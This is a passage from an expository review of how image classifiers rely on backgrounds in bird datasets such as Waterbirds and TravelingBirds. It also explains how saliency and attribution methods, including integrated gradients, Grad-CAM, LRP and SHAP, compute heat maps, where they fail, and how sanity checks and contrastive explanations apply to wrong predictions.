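The blanked pictures give a rough idea of how much this matters. They contain no scene, so a difference in accuracy between blanked CUB and blanked Waterbirds must have another cause. The difference is 9.0 points for ConvNeXt-B and 3.3 for ViT-L. Subtracting it from the total drop leaves about 13 points for ConvNeXt-B and 6 for ViT-L that the change of scene could explain. This correction could be too large, because the automatic outlines were less accurate on Waterbirds, which lowers accuracy only on the blanked test. It could also be too small, because blanking may hide a visible seam between bird and scene.

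Comparing classifiers on identical pictures avoids this problem. On the unblanked Waterbirds pictures, ViT-L scored 80.76% after training on ordinary photographs and 84.67% after training on blanked ones. Both classifiers used the same frozen network and were tested on the same pasted pictures, so the 3.9-point difference must come from what the final layer learned in training. ConvNeXt-B gained only 1.3 points.

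Some of the drop could also come from losing legitimate context, such as the reeds around a half-hidden bird. For ViT-L this can't be much, since blanking the backgrounds of ordinary CUB photographs lowered its score by only 0.9 points. Blanking the Waterbirds backgrounds raised its score by 4.9 points, so those backgrounds were misleading it. ConvNeXt-B lost 10.5 points when the CUB backgrounds were blanked, perhaps partly because it had never seen blank backgrounds in training. It can do well without the habitat, since a version fine-tuned on blanked photographs scored 90.31% on blanked CUB, compared with 89.62% for the version trained and tested with backgrounds.

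The Waterbirds and CUB test sets show the same birds, none of which the classifiers trained on. Sagawa and colleagues kept CUB's official division into training and test photographs when they built Waterbirds, and *ExMap* (2024) lists 5,794 pictures in the Waterbirds test set, exactly as many as in CUB's. Aniraj and colleagues refer only to "the Waterbirds test set". If they mistakenly included training birds, accuracy on Waterbirds would be too high, and the true drop would be larger than they reported. Only half of the birds in the test set are on the wrong kind of background, so the test is also milder than it could be.

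### TravelingBirds

A cleaner design uses pasted birds in both training and testing, so pasting can't explain a drop in accuracy from one to the other. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) introduced such a dataset, TravelingBirds. Each of the 200 CUB species is paired with its own randomly chosen type of place in the training pictures. These pairings are shuffled in the test pictures, so a black-billed cuckoo that always appeared on a forest path in training now appears in a coffee shop.

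A standard network got 62.7% of the test pictures wrong. The paper's own models, which first predict named attributes such as wing colour and then derive the species from them, got about 48% wrong. One version of these models got only about 20% wrong on ordinary CUB photographs. The paper's explanation for their advantage is that several species share each attribute, so red wings, for example, appear against several backgrounds in training, and no single background predicts them well.

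The standard network's remaining 37% accuracy is far above the 0.5% expected from guessing. It still used the bird despite the perfect correlation between species and scene, perhaps because pretraining on ImageNet had already given it useful bird features.

Attribute models can also suffer from causal confusion. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that these models often predict an attribute from something other than the body part it describes. When they restricted a network to small image patches, the accuracy with which species could be predicted from its attribute scores fell from 72% to 43%. The lost information could include the background, but also the bird's pose and its other body parts.

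### Differences between networks

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, compared many more networks by adding random noise either to the object or to its background. Their dataset has about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes, one of which is "bird". If *a*_bg is the accuracy with a noisy background, *a*_fg the accuracy with a noisy object and *ā* the average of the two, their measure of relative foreground sensitivity is

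(*a*_bg − *a*_fg) / (2 · min(*ā*, 1 − *ā*)).

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy, so the measure runs from −1 to 1. Negative values mean that background noise lowers accuracy more than object noise does. A network with 80% accuracy under background noise and 60% under object noise scores 0.2/0.6, or 0.33.

Most networks were more sensitive to the object overall. ResNets trained to withstand small malicious changes to the image had the lowest scores, followed by networks trained with SimCLR, a method that learns without labels. CLIP training also tended to lower the score. Standard vision transformers relied more on the object as the noise increased, while the scores of ResNets hardly changed. For birds and ships, noise in the background often did more harm than noise on the object. The networks seemed to recognise some of the birds partly by twigs and feeders.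 Adding noise is a milder test than swapping the background, because it obscures the original scene without supplying evidence for another class.

Aniraj and colleagues' figures date from 2023, but more recent encoders still rely on backgrounds. Zaazou and Thomas trained a simple classifier on top of SigLIP 2 with the standard Waterbirds training set, and its worst-group accuracy was 67.4%. This fell to 21.9% when the background matched the label in every training picture. They also tested SigLIP 2, without further training, on real photographs of bramblings and bulbuls, which have no pasting artefacts. It classified only 36.3% correctly for the worst combination of species and background.

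Janouskova and colleagues report a milder effect across many kinds of animals. SigLIP 2 recognised 91.95% of animals photographed in common surroundings and 82.42% of those in rare ones. Cropping the rare-surroundings photographs to the animal raised its accuracy by only 0.6 points, so much of this gap may have other causes, such as animals that are harder to see. The same crop raised a small ConvNeXt's accuracy by 6 points, which suggests that this model relied more on the surroundings.

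Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, checked for pasting artefacts directly. Li used 20 ImageNet classifiers to find the most harmful way of matching eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background, then tested 20 others on new pictures. Before this test, Li pasted each object back onto its own background and excluded the six test classifiers whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 in 800. For the remaining 14, average accuracy was 50.3% with random matching and 43.7% with the harmful matching. Much of the difference came from aeroplanes in front of buildings and trucks on the sea. Classifiers trained on more than the standard ImageNet data lost 4.6 points, while the others lost 7.2.

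In some tests, models choose the label of the new background more often than the label of the subject. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) gave CLIP video frames in which a person performing one action appeared in the setting of a different action. CLIP named the action that belonged to the setting 15.07% of the time and the person's action 4.32% of the time.

The way a classifier computes its answer can add to the problem. A diffusion classifier picks the label that best helps an image generator reconstruct the picture. Because it measures the error over all pixels, a large background can outweigh a small object. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) found such a classifier more sensitive than an ordinary one to every background change tested.

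### Telling background errors from other errors

A prediction can disagree with the label for reasons other than the background. The network may be unable to tell two similar species apart, or it may be right and the label wrong. The table extends the made-up example to these cases. Every photograph is labeled A, and the classifier predicts B each time.

| Cause of the error | Bird (A, B) | Background (A, B) | Original picture | Bird in the car park |
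|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 4.0, 3.2 | 0.3, 1.6 | B by 0.5 | A by 0.8 |
| Look-alike species | 3.6, 3.8 | 0.3, 0.3 | B by 0.2 | B by 0.2 |
| Wrong label | 1.5, 4.6 | 0.3, 1.6 | B by 4.4 | B by 3.1 |

In practice only the total logits are visible, but swapping the background still separates the cases fairly well. If the network stops predicting B on most new backgrounds, the old background was responsible. If it still predicts B on every background but by a small margin, it probably can't distinguish the two birds. If the margin is large on every background, the label may be wrong, or the network may be confidently mistaking a look-alike for B, so someone who knows birds has to check the photograph.

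Mixed cases are harder, such as when the bird favours A by only 0.1 and the background favours B by 0.2. A swap would restore A here too, but the main weakness is that the network barely distinguishes the species, so almost any change to the picture could alter the result. The margin after the swap is therefore worth checking as well as the label.

Wrong and ambiguous labels can account for a good share of apparent errors. In Janouskova and colleagues' tests, the small ConvNeXt scored 82.35% on the ImageNet validation pictures and 93.12% on a subset with cleaner labels, although those pictures may also be easier. In *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis*, Bent, Houliston and colleagues (2026) recommend tracing a surprising prediction back to the training photographs that influenced it most, which can expose mislabelled ones. CUB's attribute annotations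 are less useful for deciding which species look alike. Saralajew and colleagues found that a photograph's annotation for an attribute matches the typical value for its species only about 82% of the time, and that a classifier given only these annotations names the right species 37.5% of the time.

### Birds that share a habitat

Another possible clue that the background caused an error is that the true and predicted species live in the same place. The evidence comes mainly from image retrieval, where a network receives a photograph and has to find others of the same species. In *CouCE*, Yuan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show a sandpiper photograph for which the network returned a dunlin, a plover and a stint before another bird of the right species, and they attribute the error to the shared habitat. But these are all small shorebirds, and dunlins and stints belong to the sandpiper family,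 so the network could have made the same mistake from the birds alone. Related species often share both their looks and their habitat, so a list of errors is weak evidence of reliance on the background unless the backgrounds are also swapped.

In *On Background Bias in Deep Metric Learning*, Kobs and Hotho (2022) trained retrieval networks on half of the bird species in CUB, tested them on the other half, and replaced the test backgrounds with stock images of plain colours, patterns and objects. Retrieval scores fell by about 40%, compared with about 20% for a dataset of cars photographed in varied places. Kobs and Hotho suggest that the drop was larger for birds because habitat gives clues about which birds are similar. The networks had not seen the test species in training, so they can't simply have memorised a scene for each one.

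Part of this drop must again come from the cutting and pasting. One network's score fell from 20.2 to 12.4 out of 100 when the backgrounds were replaced. After training on images with replaced backgrounds, it scored 20.6 on the original photographs and 17.4 on the altered ones. The training removed most of the drop without lowering the score on the original photographs. A gap of 3.2 points remained, possibly because the automatic outlines had cut off parts of some birds.

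### Why test accuracy hides the problem

The same reliance can correct errors. Suppose a bird of species B is half hidden in its usual habitat, and its visible parts add 3.0 to the score for A and 2.6 to the score for B. The background again adds 0.3 and 1.6. The totals are 3.3 for A and 4.2 for B, so the classifier predicts B, this time correctly. Ordinary test photographs contain many such cases, so relying on the background can raise test accuracy.

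*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) shows both effects in a Waterbirds classifier that uses named concepts. Deleting the weights of the background concepts raised accuracy by 39.7 points on landbirds over water but lowered it by 53.2 points on waterbirds over water. Accuracy on waterbirds over land also fell, by 23.2 points, so the deletion probably did more than remove evidence from the water. It seems to have tilted the classifier towards "landbird" in general. Retraining the model on bird concepts alone improved both overall and worst-group accuracy.

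Context helps current encoders on ordinary photographs as well. When Janouskova and colleagues cropped pictures to the main object, SigLIP 2's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.12% to 77.15%. Its accuracy rose from 60.93% to 64.63% on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong. The accuracy of BioCLIP, a model specialised in living things, fell from 18.58% to 13.64% on fungi, whose surroundings are a strong clue to their species. Some of these losses may come from crops that missed the right object.

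Networks with similar test accuracy can differ widely in how much they rely on the background. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares image encoders of the same size trained on the same data. The encoders were about equally accurate on ordinary pictures, but some lost more accuracy than others when the objects appeared on the backgrounds of other classes. In Aniraj and colleagues' tests, ConvNeXt-L and ViT-L were less than 2 points apart on CUB and almost 14 points apart on Waterbirds.

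## How attribution methods compute a heat map, and what the map can show

Test accuracy can't distinguish a network that relies on the bird from one that relies on its habitat, so developers often look at heat maps as well. An attribution method computes a heat map from the photograph, the trained network and a chosen output, usually the logit for the predicted species.

The methods calculate each pixel's contribution to this output differently, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means that both explanations put the features in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Sarpong and Commey argue that every method rests on assumptions, such as what it means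 for a feature to be absent, and that a heat map is meaningful only relative to those assumptions.

### Gradients and SmoothGrad

The simplest score is the gradient. If *f*(*x*) is the chosen logit for a photograph *x*, the score of pixel *i* is

∂*f* / ∂*x*ᵢ,

the rate at which the logit would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. One backward calculation through the network, much like the one that adjusts the weights in training, gives the gradient for all pixels at once. The map is as detailed as the photograph. A colour picture has three values per pixel and so three scores, which the software merges into one for display, often after dropping the minus signs.

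A gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes to the image. When a feature has already pushed the logit as high as it will go, weakening the feature slightly barely changes the logit, so the gradient is close to zero even though the feature produced the high logit. Researchers call this saturation. Gradient maps also look speckled, because the gradients of deep networks vary sharply from pixel to pixel.

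SmoothGrad reduces the speckle. It adds random noise *g*ₙ to each of *N* copies of the photograph and averages the gradients:

(1/*N*) Σₙ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ (*x* + *g*ₙ).

The resolution stays the same, but the result depends on how much noise the user adds.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by comparing the photograph with a baseline picture *x*′, usually an all-black one. The method moves from the baseline to the photograph in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the total change in the pixel:

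score of pixel *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ (*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′)) d*t*.

The map again has one score per pixel, and the scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′). If the logit for western gull is 9 on the photograph and 1 on the black picture, the scores total 8.

The main weakness is the baseline. A pixel with the same value in the image and the baseline always scores zero, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the two values. With a black baseline, a cormorant's black plumage scores zero even if the network recognises the bird by it, while white surf gets the largest possible multiplier.

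Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found such an effect in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and tested them on pictures with and without a pale watermark. Integrated gradients gave the watermark's area higher scores when the watermark was present. They then repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 0 stood for the lightest tone instead of the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, but the watermark now lowered the scores in two of the three training conditions and made no visible difference in the third, presumably because the zero baseline was now white instead of black.

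### Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation

Both of these methods alter the backward calculation. Most image networks contain units called ReLUs, which output zero whenever their input is negative. The ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU only if the unit was active. Guided backpropagation adds another condition and blocks negative gradients too. If *R* is the signal arriving from the layer above, the signal passed down is

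*R* if *R* > 0 and the unit was active, and 0 otherwise.

The resulting map is as detailed as the photograph and much cleaner than a gradient map, often with a crisp outline of the bird. However, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the map looks strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network.

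Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the logit itself and divides it among the units in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. If unit *i* has activation *a*ᵢ and feeds unit *j* through the weight *w*ᵢⱼ, its share is

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *a*ₖ*w*ₖⱼ) · *R*ⱼ.

For example, if a unit has a score of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive 4 and 2. The final map has one score per pixel, and these scores add up to the logit, apart from the network's constant terms. Using this method, Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed the source tag on the horse pictures.

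The fraction becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero, so several variants exist. LRP-ε adds a small number to the denominator, and LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately. The choice of variant can reverse the result. In the experiment with inverted colours, Clark and colleagues found that adding the watermark lowered the score of the area it covered under LRP-ε but raised it under LRP-αβ.

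### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, where the network has reduced the photograph to a small grid. In a ResNet-50, a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels becomes 2,048 feature maps of 7 × 7 cells, so each cell corresponds to a patch of 32 × 32 pixels. Let *A*ᵏ be feature map *k* and *Z* the number of cells. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a weight, its average gradient, and then adds up the weighted maps and removes negative values:

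*α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*f*/∂*A*ᵏ (summed over the cells), and heat map = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ᵏ).

The software enlarges this grid to the size of the photograph, which produces soft blobs. These can show whether the map highlights a large gull or the sea, but they are too coarse to separate the gull's bill from its eye.

Averaging the gradient can also put heat in the wrong place. Suppose a feature map has the value 1 in two cells, one over the bird and one over the water, and the logit depends only on the bird cell. The gradients are 1 and 0, so their average is 0.5 and both cells get a heat of 0.5. This can happen in a network like VGG-16, which has separate weights for each cell, but not in a ResNet-50, which averages each feature map over all cells before the last layer, so the gradient is the same everywhere.

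Two other limits apply to every network. A cell this deep responds to a much larger area than the patch it covers, so heat on the bird may partly come from the water around it. Because the formula removes negative values, a Grad-CAM map for "western gull" can't show where the background counted against that label.

### Hiding parts of the picture

The remaining methods need no access to the network's weights. They hide parts of the photograph and record what happens to the output.

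*Occlusion* covers one region at a time, often with a grey square:

score of region *r* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *r* covered).

The heat map's resolution is the size of the square. With squares of 16 × 16 pixels, mapping a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels takes 196 runs of the classifier.

*LIME* first divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour, and hides random sets of them. It then fits a simple linear model to the outputs by choosing the scores *w*ᵢ that minimise

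Σ *π*(*z*) · (*f*(*x*_z) − *w*₀ − Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ)².

Here *z*ᵢ is 1 if superpixel *i* is visible and 0 if not, *x*_z is the partly hidden picture, and *π*(*z*) gives more weight to pictures that are mostly intact.

*SHAP* is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. It reveals the superpixels one after another and credits each with the change in output when it appears. Its score is the average over all possible orders:

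*φ*ᵢ = (1/*M*!) Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where *M* is the number of superpixels, the sum runs over all orders, *S* is the set revealed before *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only *S* is visible. With 50 superpixels there are more than 10¹⁵ possible sets, so in practice programs such as KernelSHAP use a sample.

*RISE* covers the picture with *N* random, blurry masks and scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel is visible:

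score of pixel *p* = (1/(*N*·*m*)) Σₙ *f*(*x* masked by *M*ₙ) · *M*ₙ(*p*),

where *M*ₙ(*p*) is the pixel's visibility under mask *n* and *m* is the average visibility. The map has a value for every pixel but is only as fine as the grid behind the masks, and it stays noisy unless the number of masks is large.

LIME, and SHAP when run on superpixels, give each superpixel a single score, so they cannot separate a white wing from white surf in the same superpixel. All four methods also run the network on pictures unlike any in its training set. A change in output may therefore be caused by the grey square itself rather than by the loss of what it covers. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) makes this objection to deletion tests in general.

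### When either clue is enough

A small made-up model shows how far correct calculations can diverge. Suppose the output for "gull" is

*f* = min(1, bird + background),

and a photograph of a gull at sea has bird = 1 and background = 1. Either clue alone is enough for the full output.

| Method | Bird | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad (noise with standard deviation 0.5) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
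| Integrated gradients from a zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, all combinations weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| RISE | 1 | 1 |

The gradient is zero because the sum is 2, past the point where the output stops rising. Integrated gradients raises both inputs together from 0 to 1. The output climbs until each input reaches 0.5 and then stays flat, so the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. SHAP gives a credit of 1 to whichever clue appears first and 0 to the other, so each clue averages 0.5 over the two orders. The RISE scores are higher only because the method doesn't subtract a reference value. A region with no effect would score 0.75, the average output over all masks.

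The zeros from occlusion are the most misleading. The network does rely on the sea, because its output for "gull" is still 1 when a sparrow appears in front of the sea (bird = 0, background = 1). But a developer who covers the sea and sees no change might conclude that the network ignores it.

Integrated gradients gives the sea a score, but the score doesn't show what the network would do without it. A different model, *f* = 0.5 · bird + 0.5 · background, gets exactly the same scores on this photograph, yet removing the sea halves its output. The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline already contains the sea but no bird, integrated gradients gives zero to both clues in the first model, because the output is 1 all the way along the path. With only two clues, running the network on all four combinations of bird and background would show what it does without either or both. Methods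 that search over subsets of regions extend this idea to whole pictures.

### A background that helps without predicting the label

Another made-up model produces a high score for a background that has nothing to do with the species. Suppose two species differ only in their wings, which are pale (*z* = 1) or dark (*z* = −1). The wing's brightness in the photograph is *x*₁ = *z* + *η*, where *η* is the strength of the light that day. Behind the bird is a grey rock with brightness *x*₂ = *η*. The light is equally strong for both species on average, so nobody could guess the species from the rock. But the best model uses it anyway:

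*f* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *z* + *η* − *η* = *z*.

Statisticians call a variable like *x*₂ a suppressor. It improves predictions by cancelling noise in a variable that predicts the label, although it doesn't predict the label on its own. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same equations, but not the bird example.

The gradient is 1 for the wing and −1 for the rock, so they look equally important when the signs are removed. For a dark-winged bird in light of strength 2, *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 2. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline, occlusion with zeros, and SHAP with hidden inputs set to zero all assign 1 to the wing and −2 to the rock, so the rock is the brightest part of the heat map when the signs are removed.

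*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a more realistic version, in which the two inputs share only part of their noise. If the noise has standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ and correlation *c*, the best linear model gives the suppressor −*c* · *s*₁/*s*₂ times the weight of the useful input. With one set of values from the paper (*c* = 0.8, *s*₁² = 0.8, *s*₂² = 0.5), this ratio is about −1.01. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all give the suppressor a nonzero score.

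A few measures in the paper give the rock a score of exactly zero, and all of them use statistics of the training data. One of them, Pattern, takes the covariance between each input and the model's output. In the bird example the output equals *z*, which varies with the wing's brightness but not with the rock's, so the covariance is 1 for the wing and 0 for the rock.

### Should a score describe the model or the data?

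Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, regard high scores for suppressors as a defect. They want a feature to get a significant score only if it is statistically associated with the label, because they think people who use heat maps to check a model need this to be true. A developer who saw a bright rock might conclude that the network is causally confused and retrain it to ignore the rock, which would make it less accurate. The usual tests of heat maps delete the highest-scoring features and rate a method higher if the model's performance drops. Deleting the rock leaves *z* + *η*, which is a worse prediction than *z*, so methods get better ratings on these tests for highlighting suppressors.

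The opposing view is that the score is correct because the model uses the rock. If someone lightens only the rock, the output changes, which is what reliance means. Haufe and colleagues write of a similar example that changing the suppressor would not affect the output at all. Their claim holds for stronger light at the scene, which brightens wing and rock together and leaves the difference between them unchanged, but not for an edit to the rock's pixels alone.

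Researchers have the same disagreement about how SHAP should fill in hidden features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two options in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* For "interventional" values, SHAP fills in hidden features without regard to the visible ones, while for "observational" values it uses what is likely given the visible ones. In one test, they trained a model to predict deaths without giving it people's body mass index. The index had an interventional value of zero but a nonzero observational value, because it correlates with inputs that the model did use.

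Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between interventional and observational values depends on the purpose. For a bank's loan model, changing the features with the highest interventional values lowered the predicted risk of default much more than changing those with the highest observational values. In simulated genetic data, where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the outcome, the observational values identified more of the 40. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) rejects this division and argues that observational values are true to both the model and the data.

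Scores that follow the model's computation seem more useful for detecting causal confusion. Observational values could highlight the sea even for a network that uses only the gull's bill, because sea and bill occur together. Someone can check separately whether a feature correlates with the label in the training photographs by labelling the backgrounds and counting how often each occurs with each species. In the rock example, the count would show no link between the rock's brightness and the species, so the rock isn't a spurious feature and the network isn't causally confused.

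The network could still fail on a bird pasted into a scene with different light, because the light on the rock would no longer match the light on the wing. Suppressors might therefore account for a small part of the drop in accuracy on Waterbirds.

### Testing the methods with random weights

A map that looks the same whether or not the network has been trained can't show what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues based two sanity checks on this idea. The first replaces the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first, and compares the map after each step with the original. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

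In the weights test, gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation maps did not, even when every weight was random. On a photograph of a junco, a kind of sparrow, the integrated gradients map still showed the bird's shape after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original. The shape stayed visible because integrated gradients multiplies by the pixel values, and a photograph multiplied by random numbers still looks somewhat like the photograph.

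Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defend integrated gradients in *A Note about*, a response to an earlier workshop version of this study. The workshop paper had removed the signs from the scores and used pictures of handwritten digits, in which nearly 80% of the pixels are black. With a black baseline, those pixels score zero for any network, so two unrelated maps agree on most of the picture. The rank correlation between the original and randomised maps fell to zero when Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs. It fell to about 0.4 when they removed the signs but left out the black pixels, the same as for one digit multiplied by two different sets of random numbers. The scores therefore depend on the network's weights, but a heat map that shows only the size of the scores can hide this.

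Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object on causal grounds that the training task confounds the comparison between maps for trained and random networks, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures researchers test it on. For example, a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a correct map for the trained network should highlight the digit, and a map for a random network might too. If the two maps look alike, the cause may be the task rather than the method.

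Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, each picture combined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient each highlighted both halves for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that comparing maps from trained and random networks, even when done carefully, is too weak a check to favour one method over the other.

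Their examples show that guided backpropagation does depend on the weights in some tasks. But most bird photographs have one main object, like the ImageNet pictures in the original check, so a crisp outline of the bird could still appear whatever the network has learned.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise using the check to rank methods. They prove that maps of pure noise get nearly the best possible score, because the maps before and after randomisation have nothing in common. They also show that randomising the later layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. For example, if the early layers don't respond to a patch of smooth water, no later layer can either, so a good map should leave that patch dark before and after randomisation. In a ResNet-34, randomising one late layer left the logits strongly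 correlated with the original ones, because connections in this design bypass the layer.

Binder and colleagues instead blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured how far the output fell. Guided backpropagation and LRP did better on this test than gradients and integrated gradients, though the test has its own weaknesses, including that it rewards maps for highlighting suppressors. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should depend on the weights, but recommend the randomization check only as a yes-or-no test of this.

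Researchers now mostly use it that way. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two corrected versions, one that averages out noise and one that avoids biased measures of similarity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still uses a version of the original as a complementary test but acknowledges its shortcomings.

In recent studies, the results also depended heavily on what the researchers randomised and how they compared the maps. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease, tested 40 pictures of apple leaves. When only the final classifier was randomised, the rank correlation with the original map was 0.75 for SmoothGrad and 0.39 for Grad-CAM. The paper describes this as a partial failure of SmoothGrad, although Binder and colleagues' argument implies that some similarity is reasonable when the earlier layers are intact. When the middle layers were randomised too, SmoothGrad's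 correlation fell to between 0.20 and 0.32. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomised whole networks and found that LIME and KernelSHAP maps then ranked the pixels very differently. But on two of the networks the maps kept nearly the same shapes, with a correlation of about 0.86 on a measure of local outlines, because the superpixels come from the photograph, not the network.

A stricter test compares trained networks that have learned different things. Clark and colleagues did this with their watermark, which appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, and on half of each in another. Networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark, since they became much less accurate when it no longer matched the label. Yet with either training set, the watermark's area scored about twice the picture's average. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained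 45–67% of the variation in these scores, depending on the method, while the network's training set explained only 2–3%.

Clark and colleagues used absolute values, which Sundararajan and Taly had criticised, so maps that keep the signs might separate the networks better. But many heat maps leave the signs out, and a bright watermark on such a map is weak evidence that the network relies on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues had better evidence that their network relied on the horse tag, because they also removed the tag and pasted it elsewhere.

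### What a heat map leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate heat map shows only which parts of the image influenced the network. If the water behind a gull is bright on the map, the network may be responding to the water's colour, the texture of the waves, the horizon or the overall brightness of the scene. Each would lead to different errors, so a network that relies on blue should also misclassify a land bird against a clear sky, while one that relies on waves should not. Heat on the bird is also ambiguous, since it could come from the wing pattern or from a photographer's signature printed across the bird.

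A heat map also doesn't show what would happen if the highlighted part changed. In the earlier example of a bird of species A in species B's habitat, the background contributed 1.6 to B's logit, so a method that compares the habitat with a blank, neutral baseline would give it a score of 1.6. Moving the bird to the car park lowered B's logit by only 1.2, because the car park also contributed 0.4.

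In that example the contributions add together, so anyone who knew the car park's contribution could calculate the effect of the swap. In a real network, contributions may interact, as in the model where either clue was enough. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) cites a proof that, under very general assumptions, even a large positive score from the classical methods doesn't establish that a feature matters to the prediction.

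## Explaining a wrong prediction

A wrong prediction involves at least two outputs, the logit of the species the network predicted and the logit of the true species. Someone investigating the error may want to know what supported each species and what made the predicted species' logit higher. A heat map explains a single output, so what it shows depends on which output the user chooses.

### Choosing the output

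The earlier example of a bird of species A in species B's habitat shows how much this choice matters. The network predicted B, with a logit of 4.8 for B and 4.3 for A. Suppose an attribution method compares the photograph with a blank baseline and recovers every contribution exactly.

| Output explained | Score of the bird | Score of the background |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of B (predicted) | 3.2 | 1.6 |
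| Logit of A (true) | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| B minus A | −0.8 | 1.3 |

The bird raises A's logit more than B's, and the network would have predicted A without the background. The map for the difference between the two logits shows this, because subtraction removes whatever raises both equally, such as evidence of feathers and a bill. A developer who saw only the map for B would probably conclude that the network had confused two similar birds, because that map is brightest on the bird, which contributes twice as much to B's logit as the background does.

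For gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and SHAP, the map for "B minus A" is B's map minus A's, provided both maps keep their signs and use the same settings. Grad-CAM removes negative values at the end, so subtracting two finished maps can give a different result. The user has to compute the Grad-CAM map from the difference between the logits instead.

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) framed such explanations of image classifiers as answers to "Why P, rather than Q?". The mathematics is simple when the last layer is linear. With *h* for the network's features and *w* for the last-layer weights of a class, the difference is

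*f*_B − *f*_A = (*w*_B − *w*_A) · *h*,

apart from a constant. As *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) points out, only one direction among the features matters for the choice between two classes.

The user also has to choose the rival class. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) subtracts either the average of all other logits or a smooth maximum that gives most weight to the largest. If a network mistakes one gull species for another, subtracting the average over the 199 other species would leave features that all gulls share in the explanation. The true species is a better rival for explaining an error.

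Probabilities already contain a contrast. With two species, the gradient of B's probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*) times the gradient of *f*_B − *f*_A, so both maps have the same pattern. With 200 species, the gradient of ln *p*_B is

∂*f*_B − Σⱼ *p*ⱼ ∂*f*ⱼ,

which compares B with all species in proportion to their probabilities. A true species with a low probability barely counts in this sum. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025) notes that computing gradients from the probability was already common practice, but credits the resulting maps with showing clearly which areas matter for a class.

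Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, apply the same idea to concepts, which are recurring visual patterns that an algorithm extracts from a network's features. They extracted ten concepts from a ResNet-50's features for beagles and measured each one's effect on the beagle logit minus the English foxhound logit. One of the beagle concepts favoured the foxhound. Several others strongly raised both logits, so their effects on the difference largely cancelled out, which may help explain why the network often confuses the two breeds. The effects cancelled less between beagles and Rhodesian ridgebacks, which the network confuses less often.

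To test the scores, Visser and colleagues removed concepts from the network's features for 202 pairs of classes. Removing the two highest-ranked concepts moved the difference between the logits in the expected direction more than removing two random ones. They advise against reading much into the exact size of the scores, because the ten concepts only approximate the original features.

### Searching for regions that restore the right label

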